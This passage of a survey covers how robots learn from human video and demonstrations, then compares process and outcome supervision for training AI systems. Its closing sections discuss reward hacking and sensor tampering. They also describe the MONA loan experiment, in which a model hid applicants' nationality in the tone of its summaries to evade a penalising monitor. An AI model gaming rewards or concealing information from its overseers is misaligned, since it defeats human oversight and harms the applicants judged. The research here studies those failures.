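The target moves to the next waypoint only when the object has reached the current one, so a slow robot isn't cut off for falling behind. When the target moves, the object is suddenly far from it, and the sum of the two brackets can fall from nearly 2 to nearly 0. Without the last term, the robot might earn more by holding the object just short of each waypoint. That term adds 2 whenever the target moves, which always makes up for the drop.

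X-Sim then goes back to copying to train a second policy that works from camera images alone. This is necessary because the policy trained on the reward needs the objects' exact positions, which are available in the simulator but not in a real kitchen. The team ran the first policy on each task in simulation, kept 500 successful attempts, and rendered them as images with varied lighting and viewpoints. They then trained the second policy on these images with behaviour cloning. Copying is much safer at this stage because both policies control the same robot body, and the images show most of the information the first policy uses.

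The five tasks were moving a mustard bottle, putting corn in a basket, putting a shoe on a rack, lining up two letters, and hanging a mug by its handle. Each method had ten tries per task and earned credit for each of three stages. X-Sim made about 30% more progress on average than the baselines. One baseline painted over the person's hand in the video and the robot's arm during use, and it rarely got further than approaching the object. The other retargeted the path of the person's hand relative to the object. It did well on the kitchen tasks, where a person and a gripper move in much the same way, but poorly on the tabletop tasks, where the arm couldn't follow the hand's movements or the objects responded differently to the gripper. Retargeting may be good enough when the robot can do what the hand did, and it needs no simulator.

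On the letter task, X-Sim made 83.3% progress, compared with 43.3% for Human2Sim2Robot. Dan and colleagues attribute the gap to the inputs the robots use when deployed, so the result isn't a test of the two rewards. X-Sim uses camera images, while Human2Sim2Robot has to keep estimating the object's position, and small tracking errors can put it in situations it never encountered in training.

With one minute of human video, X-Sim moved the mustard bottle successfully in 90% of trials. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 70%, using ten minutes of demonstrations in which a person steered the robot. The one minute doesn't include the time needed to scan the kitchen and the bottle, or the computing time for training in simulation.

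### A robot more able than its teacher

A person demonstrating a task may have to steer a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only one axis at a time, although the arm can move along all of them at once. The recordings then show slow, segmented movements. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* how a robot could learn the task from such recordings without also learning the joystick's limits.

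Their reward measures progress towards the goal. A network learns to give each state in a demonstration a *goal proximity*,

f(s) = δ^(steps left to the goal)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, the final state has a proximity of 1, the state before it has 0.9, and a state ten steps from the end has 0.35. The robot's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is f(s′) − f(s). When we add up these rewards over an attempt, the values in the middle cancel, like the bonuses and charges in the previous section:

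[f(s₁) − f(s₀)] + [f(s₂) − f(s₁)] + … + [f(s_T) − f(s_{T−1})] = f(s_T) − f(s₀)

The total therefore depends only on where the robot starts and ends. Before discounting, a robot that starts ten steps from the goal earns 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 for reaching it by any route. Discounting favours faster routes. With γ at 0.99 and proximity growing by a constant factor along each route, a ten-step route earns 0.617 and a five-step route earns 0.636. A reward for following the object's path, by contrast, would penalise the robot for taking a shortcut.

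However, the network learns the proximity only of states in the demonstrations. The earlier method that Li and colleagues built on pushes the proximity of other states towards zero. A shortcut through such states would still earn 0.65 in the plain sum. But the first step away from the demonstrated route brings an immediate penalty of 0.35, and a robot that hasn't yet found its way to the goal gets no later reward to offset it. The robot that had learned to tip the plate but not to lift it had the same problem.

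Their solution fills in the missing values from the robot's own attempts. To check a value, the system runs the network several times with random parts switched off, and accepts the value if the outputs vary no more than they do for the demonstrated states. When an attempt passes from one state with an accepted value to another, the states in between get values that rise smoothly from the first to the second. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route ten steps from the goal and rejoins it four moves later, two steps from the goal. The system treats the three states in between as eight, six and four steps away, with proximities of 0.43, 0.53 and 0.66. Every step of the shortcut now earns a reward. The robot still has to find its way back to the route once by chance, and early in training the system uses few of the filled-in values, in case they are wrong.

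In a simple grid, the demonstrations ran along the top row and down the right-hand column, while the learner could also move diagonally. Only the new method found the diagonal route. In a simulated maze, the teacher could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration. The new method always reached the goal, compared with 69% of the time for GAIL, 51% for GAIfO and 12% for behaviour cloning. GAIfO often failed even though it used accelerations outside the teacher's range throughout, so the robot needed a reward that made sense away from the teacher's route as well as more powerful actions.

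The filled-in values made only a modest difference in the maze, where the earlier proximity method averaged 113 steps and the new one averaged 100. They mattered more in a pushing task where the teacher had a twentieth of the robot's range, and the earlier method did substantially worse than the new one.

On a real arm that had to pick up an object, the cloned policy reproduced the joystick's slow movements and took 100 seconds. The new policy took 12 seconds, or 11 according to the paper's conference abstract (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

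The method assumes that the teacher's slowness was a limitation. Li and colleagues note that people also restrict a robot's movements during demonstrations for safety. A reward for progress is the same whether the teacher was slow because of a clumsy joystick or a sensible speed limit. As with the infants and the lamp, someone has to decide whether the odd behaviour is part of the task. Here the designer decides in advance by rewarding only progress.

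### When the body matters too

Copying a person's movements makes more sense when the robot is shaped like a person. If the robot has to jump and throw a ball without falling over, the way a person does it is a useful guide. The designer then has to combine a reward for moving like the person with a reward for what happens to the object.

Adding a robot's score for copying body movements to its score for moving the object biases it towards copying and leaves it poor at handling the object, according to *HumanX* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Suppose one robot mimes a throw almost perfectly but drops the ball, scoring 0.9 for its body and 0.1 for the ball. Another moves awkwardly but gets the ball roughly where it should go, scoring 0.5 for each. Both total 1.0, and miming is easier to learn.

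HumanX adds a reward for the relation between the body and the object. It draws a line from each of many points on the body to the centre of the object, and rewards the robot when the lengths and directions of these lines match those in the example. If a ball arrives 10 cm further to the left than in the example, the robot can't meet it by copying the old hand positions, but it can keep the lines between its hands and the ball the same by reaching 10 cm further to the left.

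In a simulated task of catching a basketball and shooting it, a competing method that added the two rewards together never succeeded. A basic version of HumanX succeeded 93.4% of the time on the throw it had trained on, but only 4.9% of the time on new throws. The final version reached 64.7% on new throws. Most of that improvement came from training on 50 artificial variations of the example, so the reward alone did not produce a flexible skill.

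The team taught a real humanoid robot nine skills, each from one video. The robot picked up a box in 43 of 50 trials, caught and returned a basketball in 41, and kicked back a football in 42. It also made 7 of 10 layups without any sensor to track the ball.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DeVI*, combine the rewards by multiplying them:

R = R_body × R_object × R_contact

If only the body and ball scores were multiplied, the robot that mimes the throw would score 0.09 and the awkward one 0.25. Multiplying prevents a robot from making up for neglecting the object by moving its body well. But Wang and colleagues found that the reward in an earlier system, which also multiplied its terms, was hard to balance against the terms that keep movements smooth, and that system performed badly in their tests. Neither team compared adding with multiplying while keeping everything else the same.

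DeVI is also relevant to how detailed the target should be. Its demonstrations are videos that an AI model generates from a written description, such as a person taking a photograph. These videos have no depth, so the object's position in three dimensions has to be estimated. In tests where the true position was known, three programs that do this were off by 22 to 40 cm on average. Kim and colleagues instead track points on the object across the flat image, view the simulated object through a virtual camera, and reward the character when the same points appear in the same places. The simulated object starts from a known position and moves only when something touches it, so physics rules out many of the paths that would look right on the flat image but couldn't happen.

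Simulated human characters successfully imitated nine of ten videos with this target, but only one with any of the three reconstructed paths. The flat target also worked better when the true path was available from motion-capture recordings, where 46.7% of attempts met a strict standard, compared with 20% when the reward tracked the object's full position and orientation. Kim and colleagues think that the full target constrained the object too tightly while the character was still learning.

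A useful target keeps the details that show the learner what to do next, as long as the recording measures them reliably. In the plate task, the robot needed information from the part of the path that was left out. DeVI lost mostly errors, and perhaps some needless constraints, by leaving out depth.

How much copying the body helps also depends on the task. Fingertip tracking added little for Lum and colleagues, whose robot had a hand quite unlike a person's and only had to move an object. In DeVI, natural human movement is part of the goal, and the character has a human body.

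### What these systems still need

Human2Sim2Robot and X-Sim work only with rigid objects, because they describe an object by a single position and orientation, which a wet cloth doesn't have. HumanX also can't handle soft objects or objects that the robot has to cut or peel. DeVI can open a simulated microwave or washing machine, which have moving parts.

Each system also needs a way to locate the object. Human2Sim2Robot's tracker works poorly with shiny and symmetrical objects, and needs a scan of the object in advance. For skills that involved responding to a moving object or person, the HumanX robot relied on 14 motion-capture cameras around a 5-by-5-metre space. X-Sim needs a tracker to process the original video, but can work without one after training.

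The reward depends only on what the tracker follows. In the pitcher task, the robot succeeded if it lifted the pitcher by the handle and held the spout above the saucepan. The task used no water, and neither the reward nor the test would have detected a spill.

All of these methods practice mostly or entirely in a simulator, so the simulator must be accurate enough for the skill to carry over to a real robot. X-Sim used default values for mass and friction and left better estimates to future work. Li and colleagues' method also needs a definite final state to measure progress against, which rules out open-ended jobs such as keeping a kitchen tidy.

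Most of these robots learn one task at a time. A Human2Sim2Robot policy trained to put a plate in a rack can't pour from a pitcher, and each new task needs its own video and up to a day of training. HumanX can merge several skills into one policy, but only after training a separate policy for each.

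## Robots that learn from human motion at scale, and tests of whether they grasp the purpose

Unlike most of the robots in the previous section, a large model that copies actions can learn many tasks at once, and people can supply thousands of hours of examples with their hands. The best evidence against giving up on copying actions comes from recent experiments showing that robots with grippers can learn from these human movements after enough varied training on robot data.

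### A person as one more robot

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, started from π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Such models learn mostly by behaviour cloning, from recordings of people steering robots. The team added people to the training data as if they were another type of robot:

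1. People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist while they repeated four tasks, for 14 hours in all.
2. Software tracked the movement of the head and of points on both hands.
3. From points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger, the team calculated a single position and orientation for each hand. The path of this "gripper" became the person's action, and the movement of the head stood in for the movement of the robot's base.
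4. Annotators described each short stretch in words, such as "pick up the spice bottle".
5. The team trained π0.5 on an equal mix of human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. The model learned to predict the next description and the next movement, with the same training objectives for both bodies.

The training objective didn't specify which human movements matched which robot movements. But step 3 already involves a choice about how they match, because it keeps the path of the hand and ignores most finger movement. The team didn't try to estimate when a human "gripper" was open, so the model learned to open and close the robot's gripper from robot data alone.

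Each of the four tests included something that only the human recordings had shown.

| Test | What only people had shown | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | An unfamiliar bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

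The first two rows give success rates, the third gives a score for objects put in the right place, and the last gives sorting accuracy. Kareer and colleagues say that human data nearly doubled performance, which is true of the tidying tasks but not of clearing the table. They ran only 20 to 40 trials per test. If each version had 30 trials, the gain on the dresser would be about twice its standard error, so its size is quite uncertain.

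The egg test is the most informative. The robot data included putting eggs in cartons but not sorting them, and 57% is close to what random placement would give. The robot could already make the movements, so it only had to learn the sorting rule from people.

To find out what made this possible, the team repeated the tests with models trained on different shares of the scenes and tasks in their robot data. Human recordings didn't help models trained on none or a quarter of that variety. They clearly helped models trained on three-quarters or more, most of all when the earlier training also included other types of robot. More robot training by itself hardly improved egg sorting, but it made the human recordings much more useful.

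Kareer and colleagues suggest that varied training leads a model to represent human and robot behaviour in the same way. They plotted the model's internal representations in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. Without earlier robot training, the human and robot points formed separate clusters, which overlapped more as that training became more varied. This fits their explanation, but the overlap may have accompanied the improvement without causing it.

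In the tidying tasks, one part of the model chose the next step in words and another carried it out. Human data improved both, so the robots learned more than a list of steps. When only the first part had trained on human data, the robot responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by reaching for bottles already on the tray. When only the second part had trained on it, the model kept giving the instruction to pick up a bottle long after the robot had done so. Training both parts on human data worked best.

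For the dresser and egg tasks, human data was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. On the table-clearing task, the model scored 25% with human data alone and 65% with the robot's own data. Demonstrations from a different robot arm also helped on that task, but less than the robot's own data, so the model could use human data in much the same way as data from an unfamiliar robot.

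In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit from a small number of human demonstrations, which nearly doubled performance in unseen environments but slightly reduced it in familiar ones.

In all four of Kareer and colleagues' tests, the robot could already pick things up and put them down in its own way, and its gripper could roughly follow the path of a hand. The people also adapted to the robot by repeating each task in separate attempts and keeping their hands in view. These results show that copying can extend a robot's existing skills to new places, objects and rules, but not that it can teach a robot a movement that its body performs differently from a person's.

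### What more human video improves

Other teams have used far more than 14 hours of human recordings. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes two such systems, EgoScale, which trained on over 20,000 hours, and Dyna-2, which trained on a million. EgoScale's error in predicting actions fell by about the same amount each time its training data doubled. But an average error can hide which parts of a movement have improved, and a model that predicts movements better may not be much better at the task.

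In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined both issues. They trained models on 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours of first-person human video, keeping the robot data and the amount of training fixed. Each action specified the position and orientation of both wrists and all ten fingertips. They compared a vision-language-action model with a *world-action model*, which predicts future video as well as actions.

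Training on all the video instead of 1% of it reduced the error in predicting where the wrists would go by about 20% for the first model and 19% for the second on recordings from a real robot, and by 15% and 10% on simulated kitchen tasks. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip poses did not consistently fall. Yuan and colleagues suspect that software estimates hand poses from video too inaccurately to capture small finger movements. Human and robot fingers may also need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

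They then trained the models further on simulated robot data and tested each on 240 attempts at kitchen tasks. With a hundred times as much human video, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model (13 more successes) and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model (14 more). Chance could explain a difference of this size in one model, but both models improved and their prediction errors fell too, so a small real gain is more likely.

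The mix of video also mattered. Models trained on a single source had wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those of models trained on a similar amount of video from several sources, although Yuan and colleagues note that differences in robot supervision contributed to this gap. According to *Ego4WAM* (2026), it is still unclear which properties of human data help robots most.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the idea about shared representations by dividing the distance between the average human and robot representations by the spread within each group. With more human video, this ratio fell in the vision-language-action model but not consistently in the world-action model, even though that model also improved. Human and robot representations may therefore not need to move closer together for a robot to learn from people.

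### Descriptions that robots can share

The path of a wrist may transfer well because it means much the same thing for any arm with a hand at the end. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, compared several descriptions of this kind. They trained models on three types of simulated robot arm, then gave each model 50 demonstrations per task on a new arm. Besides actions, the models learned to output one or more of these:

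- boxes around the objects to be handled
- the next motion in words, such as "move left and down"
- a trace of the path that the gripper would take across the camera image

Each type of description improved transfer overall. Traces helped most, then words, then boxes. Training on all three worked best for two of the new robots. For the third, which had a type of gripper missing from the earlier data, traces alone worked better.

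On three of the four tasks, the combination raised the success rate by 5 percentage points when the model had only the new robot's demonstrations. The gain was 15 points with another 900 demonstrations per task from other robots, and 19 points with 3,000. The descriptions therefore helped more when the model had more demonstrations from other robots. On the fourth task, turning on a tap, the gain fell from 22 points to 4 and then to 1 as demonstrations were added. Taps varied less than the objects in the other tasks, so the descriptions probably added less once the models had the extra demonstrations.

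In another test, the team removed the actions from the other robots' data and trained only on boxes and traces. The model then learned actions from the new robot's 50 demonstrations. On two tasks that involved moving objects between a counter and a sink, its success rate was 14 points higher than with the new robot's data alone, and 11 points higher than when the other robots' data included actions but no descriptions. So data on what to handle and where the gripper went helped more than data on the exact commands. Training on both was better still, and training without the other robots' actions didn't help the robot with the unfamiliar gripper.

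On two real robot arms, simulated data from other robots improved task progress by only 7% without descriptions. Adding descriptions raised it by a further 28%. In simulation, the models did about as well when they output actions directly, without writing a description first, so the benefit comes mainly from what they learn in training.

A trace still describes the robot's own movement, unlike an object-centric reward. It transferred well here between single arms that did the same tasks in similar kitchens. But a one-armed robot wouldn't learn how to drape a cloth from a trace of one gripper if its teacher had held the cloth by two corners.

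In *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separate the slow, overall shape of a movement from its fast details and encode the shape in an "Intent token". To transfer a skill from one demonstration, they insert this token into the model, which then fills in the details. This can help a robot adapt, but the shape of a movement isn't its purpose. The same sweep of an arm can clear crumbs from a table or knock a cup off it. To test whether a robot has grasped the purpose, researchers need a situation where the same purpose requires a different movement.

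### The Imitator Game

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark, *The Imitator Game*, around such situations. A robot receives a video of a person doing a task and has to do it in its own scene, which may differ from the person's. In one example, the person makes tea with a tea bag.

| Level | What is in the robot's scene | What the robot can still reproduce | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
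| L0 | The same objects in the same places | The motion | 0.42 |
| L1 | The same objects in different places | The final state of the objects | 0.42 |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag | The task of making tea | 0.39 |
| L3 | Matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose, a hot drink | 0.29 |

The team collected 11,700 pairs of human and real-robot recordings, and another 10,000 pairs with a simulated robot. The table shows success rates averaged across four models on a two-armed robot. Each model had trained on 15, 30 or 45 tasks, then on ten demonstrations of each of five new tasks. People judged the attempts without knowing the model or the level.

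On new tasks, most of the drop between L2 and L3 came from XSkill, a model that learns a set of skills shared by human and robot videos. Its success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.29, while the average for the other three models fell from 0.33 to 0.29. On tasks from the original training, XSkill fell only from 0.63 to 0.57, while the other three fell from about 0.51 to 0.33. L3 was therefore the hardest level for both sets of tasks, but different models had the largest drops. Each task had only one replacement at L3, so the result for new tasks depends on five replacements.

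Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 45 raised success on new tasks from 0.34 to 0.48 at L0 and from 0.23 to 0.36 at L3, so the gap between the two levels remained.

A low score at L3 doesn't always mean the robot missed the purpose. In one task, the robot had to put a remote control away in a substitute container. Sometimes it picked up the remote and put it in the wrong place, which may well mean it misunderstood the task. At other times it let go too early or didn't lift the remote high enough, which could happen even if it was aiming for the right container.

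The simulated results also suggest that success depends partly on how easily the robot can handle an object. On familiar tasks, success was 0.63 at L3, about the same as the 0.62 at L0. Zhou and colleagues explain that the robot could often handle the simulated replacements almost as it handled the objects it had practised with, whereas a real replacement differs in weight, shape and grip. The benchmark therefore measures understanding and handling together. Researchers could separate them by offering the robot two objects that it handles equally well, only one of which serves the purpose.

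The team also checked whether the models used the demonstration at all by replacing the correct video with one of an unrelated task. On familiar tasks in simulation, this cut one model's success rate from 0.67 to zero, but another's only from 0.81 to 0.30. The second model could apparently often infer the task from the scene, so its successes are weaker evidence that it understood the person in the video.

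With no robot demonstrations of a new task, the best success rate in simulation was 0.13. On the real robot, where people judged success, three models that received the video directly reached rates between 0.25 and 0.33 after training on 45 tasks. π0.5, which received a detailed written caption instead, stayed at about 0.04. The captions may not have caused the lower rate, because π0.5 is also a different model, and its failures included a shaking arm and a gripper that closed too early.

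The benchmark varies the scene but keeps the difference between the human and robot bodies roughly the same, so it doesn't test how a robot with one arm or four would perform. In *RoboDemo* (2026), a later system succeeded about as often on familiar tasks when guided by human videos (89.5% of trials) as when guided by robot videos (90.0%).

It can also be unclear when a robot should substitute one object for another. Someone who wants tea may not want matcha, and a robot can't learn from one video of someone using a tea bag whether that person would have accepted anything else. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, argues that designers must specify whether the robot has to use a particular object or may use another that does the same job. Zhou and colleagues left out L3 for tasks such as pouring liquid medicine, where a substitution would be hazardous.

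### Matching robots by intention

Designers can also state the purpose in words and let each robot pursue it with its own skills. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Robot Behavior Adaptation through Intention Alignment*, call their version intention-aligned imitation learning. Each robot starts with a repertoire of behaviours, and people annotate motions with their goals. Training then places motions and annotations in a shared space, where behaviours with similar goals lie close together even if different robots perform them. When one robot demonstrates a behaviour, the learner selects

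b* = the behaviour b in its own repertoire that maximises similarity(goal of the demonstration, goal of b)

The demonstrator's motor commands don't have to work on the learner. For example, if a wheeled robot drives up to a blue box to monitor it, a drone could monitor the box by hovering above it. Miller's *Robots learn by imitating other robots* describes a test of this kind, in which robots had to monitor a blue box in one case and a red box in another. Chen and colleagues tested the method with seven different robots in 30 scenarios, including team tasks.

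This deals with differences in bodies more directly than *The Imitator Game* does, but it demands less of the learner, which only has to choose among behaviours it already has. If a robot has never learned to mix powder into water, knowing that someone wants a hot drink won't be enough for it to make one.

The wording of the annotations also affects which behaviours match. Steeping tea and mixing matcha should lie closer together if people label both "make a hot drink" than if they label them "make tea" and "make matcha".

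Language instructions can guide a robot better than a demonstration when they include everything that matters. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* describes a study of three laundry tasks in which language was more reliable than demonstrations, which sometimes led robots to make the wrong fold. According to the survey, video is most useful when it shows a choice that a short instruction or a picture of the goal leaves open, such as the order of the steps.

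### What scale removes and what it leaves

With enough varied robot training, designers no longer need to map a hand to a gripper in detail for every task. They still choose a shared format for the movements, but the model can learn much of the rest. When a robot already has the basic skills and can follow roughly the same path as a person, there is therefore less reason to ignore the person's actions.

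The remaining problems are mostly physical. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys what large robot models can share across bodies and what engineers must still do on each new robot. Models can share the meaning of a task, ways of recognising objects, and often the intended motion. But the same command to move slightly forward may make one robot press harder than another, because their grippers and control systems differ. A small difference can make an object slip or prevent a part from going into its slot.

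More video of hands won't directly teach robots contact skills, because a camera records where fingers go but not how hard they press. Domae and colleagues recommend collecting data on touch, force and sound, and on how robots recovered from failures. With enough such data, future models might learn to share some of these skills too.

Domae and colleagues also mapped 21 systems or groups of methods by what the robots share and where the main remaining work lies. None had safe stopping and recovery as its main remaining problem. They take this as a sign that researchers have neglected the subject, not solved it. The map is only a rough guide, since the three researchers who sorted the systems fully agreed on the main remaining work for just 10 of the 21.

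Published success rates can hide much of the work done on a new robot. Domae and colleagues looked at nine groups of systems in more detail and couldn't find counts of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries for seven of them. Two robots may both succeed 80% of the time, even if one needed ten demonstrations and the other hundreds of trials with a person ready to step in. Domae and colleagues therefore propose plotting success against the amount of work done on the new robot.

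Copying at scale also does not settle how a robot could outdo its teachers. Kareer and colleagues tested whether robots could do what people had shown them, but did not test whether the robots could find a better way.

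## Grading the result or grading the steps

A person who can't demonstrate a better way of doing a task may still recognise one. Teachers can therefore score the learner's own attempts instead of giving it examples to copy. Scoring each step of an attempt is called *process supervision*, and scoring only the final result is called *outcome supervision*.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun described grading the steps and grading the result as two ends of a spectrum. At the process end, designers break a task into parts that people understand and supervise each part directly. Designers at the outcome end train the whole system at once to get good results, as with MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of MuZero's networks predicts the next state from the current state and a move, so it looks like a model of the game.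 But training adjusted all the networks together to earn reward, so this one need not represent the game in a way that a person could interpret.

People already trust a lot of work because they understand how others did it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before anyone had seen it work, because its parts and the plan for unfolding them were well understood.

Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would do them good. Ought suggests making the question precise, searching for studies, discarding those that are badly designed or cover a different kind of patient, and combining the rest. An AI system could learn this job in three ways:

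- Copying steps. The system trains on records of an expert's searches and judgements.
- Approving steps. The system carries out its own search, and the expert scores each choice it makes.
- Grading results. The system gives an answer, and earns a reward if the answer proves correct.

Researchers often use "process-based" for both copying and approving steps. A learner that copies can use only the expert's own methods, while one trained on approval can use any method whose purpose the expert understands.

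Many systems mix these methods. WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web, learned its search queries from ratings of its final answers. An AI business adviser could imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor before the results are known and use a predictor of long-term results only to choose between options that look equally good.

One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's two arguments for grading mainly the steps is that results are often unavailable. It is impractical to wait 30 years to grade a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects, but a company can measure within minutes whether a video held someone's attention. If AI systems learn only from results, they may improve much faster at persuasion than at forecasting or policy. A good process can justify confidence in something untested, such as a new telescope, when its parts are well understood. But engineers understand those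 parts partly because they have tested them, and if nobody has tested the parts, the process may only look sensible.

The other argument is that optimising a measure of results encourages a system to game that measure. Designers can't write down a goal like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they use measures that only partly separate what seems good from what is good. A capable system might then raise its score by interfering with sensors or corrupting institutions, if that were easier than doing the job.

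They also conceded that outcome training is hard to resist, because adjusting a modular system to improve its overall score nearly always works, though the modules gradually lose their separate meanings. In 2022, they thought process-based systems were still ahead because most software used little machine learning. Outcome reward has since become a standard way to train reasoning models, as an earlier section described.

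### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two methods on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and school arithmetic problems, which are easy for current models. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day, changes his face mask twice each time, and needs masks for two days. The model reached the correct answer, 12, but one of its steps stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

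| Training | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Copying human solutions | Grader trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
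| Reward for final answers | Grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from a grader trained on final answers | The same type of grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Each grader is a *reward model*, a separate network that estimates whether a solution is correct. To train the reward model that scored steps, people marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

Rewarding final answers worked about as well as copying when only the answer mattered, and it needed a few tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But it left much more faulty reasoning. There was little difference between the grader trained only on final answers and the one trained on steps. The first agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to spot a bad step more easily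 than it can work out the answer.

The reasoning figures are noisy. Raters checked 200 solutions per model, and the 19.8% error rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. Arithmetic also favours outcome supervision, because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In other tasks, a bad step may improve the measured result, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

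Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. A grader trained on these judgements picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this is a relative gain of about 8%, and that developers would have needed about eight times as much training computation to get the same gain from a larger model. But the grader in this experiment only chose among finished solutions. Training a model to score well with such a grader is harder, because the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

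### Why step graders lost ground

DeepSeek tried step-level reward models while developing R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check, since automatic labelling may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned grader leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek still found such graders good at ranking finished answers, and says its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

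The last reason applies to any learned grader. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek also avoided using neural networks to grade results, and used fixed rules and test programs instead. So its experience supports exact checks over learned ones, and exact checks are much easier to write for answers than for steps.

Papers from 2026 describe much the same trade-off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes step rewards as denser but harder to collect, and easier to hack if designers specify them badly. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that they can produce needlessly long reasoning unless something also limits the whole answer. *VeriGate* (2026) tries to add step scores to outcome training while keeping the reliability of an exact check. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from, but step scores can still show which attempt stayed correct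 longest.

Designers can also calculate step scores from results, without people judging the steps. Suppose a model has written three steps of a solution, and 12 of 16 continuations from that point reach the right answer. After the fourth step, only 4 of 16 do. The estimated chance of success has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25, so the fourth step scores −0.5. This works for text because a computer can restart from the same point any number of times. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a robot can't do this, because nobody can restore a half-finished physical scene at will. The paper proposes another form of step reward for robots and reports that it outperforms the forms designed for language models.

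Step scores calculated this way can speed up learning, but they don't make it safer in Stuhlmüller and Byun's sense. If a trick at step four makes a wrong answer pass the final check, step four gets a high score.

### How much a final score can teach

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from results needs far more data in principle. Suppose a job has two steps, a worker can do each by method A or B, and the records show only the total score:

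- A then A scores 5
- A then B scores 3
- B then A scores 4

Switching the second step to B lowers the total by 2 points, and switching the first lowers it by 1. If these effects add up, B then B should score 2, although nobody has tried it. The totals are enough to score the individual steps.

Jia and colleagues proved a general version for learning from recorded attempts. If a designer fits step rewards to the totals, the error in predicting how well a new policy will do is at most a constant times

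H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage and is large if the new policy often takes steps that are rare in the records. The records must contain the individual steps, but not necessarily in the same sequences. If C stays the same, a job with twice as many steps needs about eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. That is a substantial increase, but far below the exponential growth that many people had feared. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. They also proved that a designer can safely score steps by how much they change the chance of success, as in the −0.5 above, but that scoring them by the chance itself can mislead the learner.

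Learning by exploration can be much harder. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an efficient method for many problems, but they also construct a two-step problem where any learner that sees only total rewards needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of features in the reward. If the learner sees a score for each step, it can get within ε of the best policy in roughly d²/ε² attempts.

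Both papers assume that the final score accurately measures everything the designer wants. They show how well a learner can work out which steps earned a score, but not what happens when the score is wrong.

### MONA

Step scores don't prevent gaming if training adds them up over the whole attempt, because the learner can use an early step to make a later one score better. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner comes to choose the action that maximises

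reward now + expected later rewards

In MONA it maximises

reward now + approval now

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The learner can still carry out long plans, but it learns only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

One experiment used simulated loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalised any mention of it. The first model then accepted or rejected the applicant based on its rewritten text. The team had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A model that ignored nationality therefore couldn't score much above 70%.

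With ordinary training, the model scored higher than that but almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, which in this data meant "accept", the summary praised a very low ratio of debt to income. When the same applicant was English, it stressed how little money was left over. When the team changed only the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on them.

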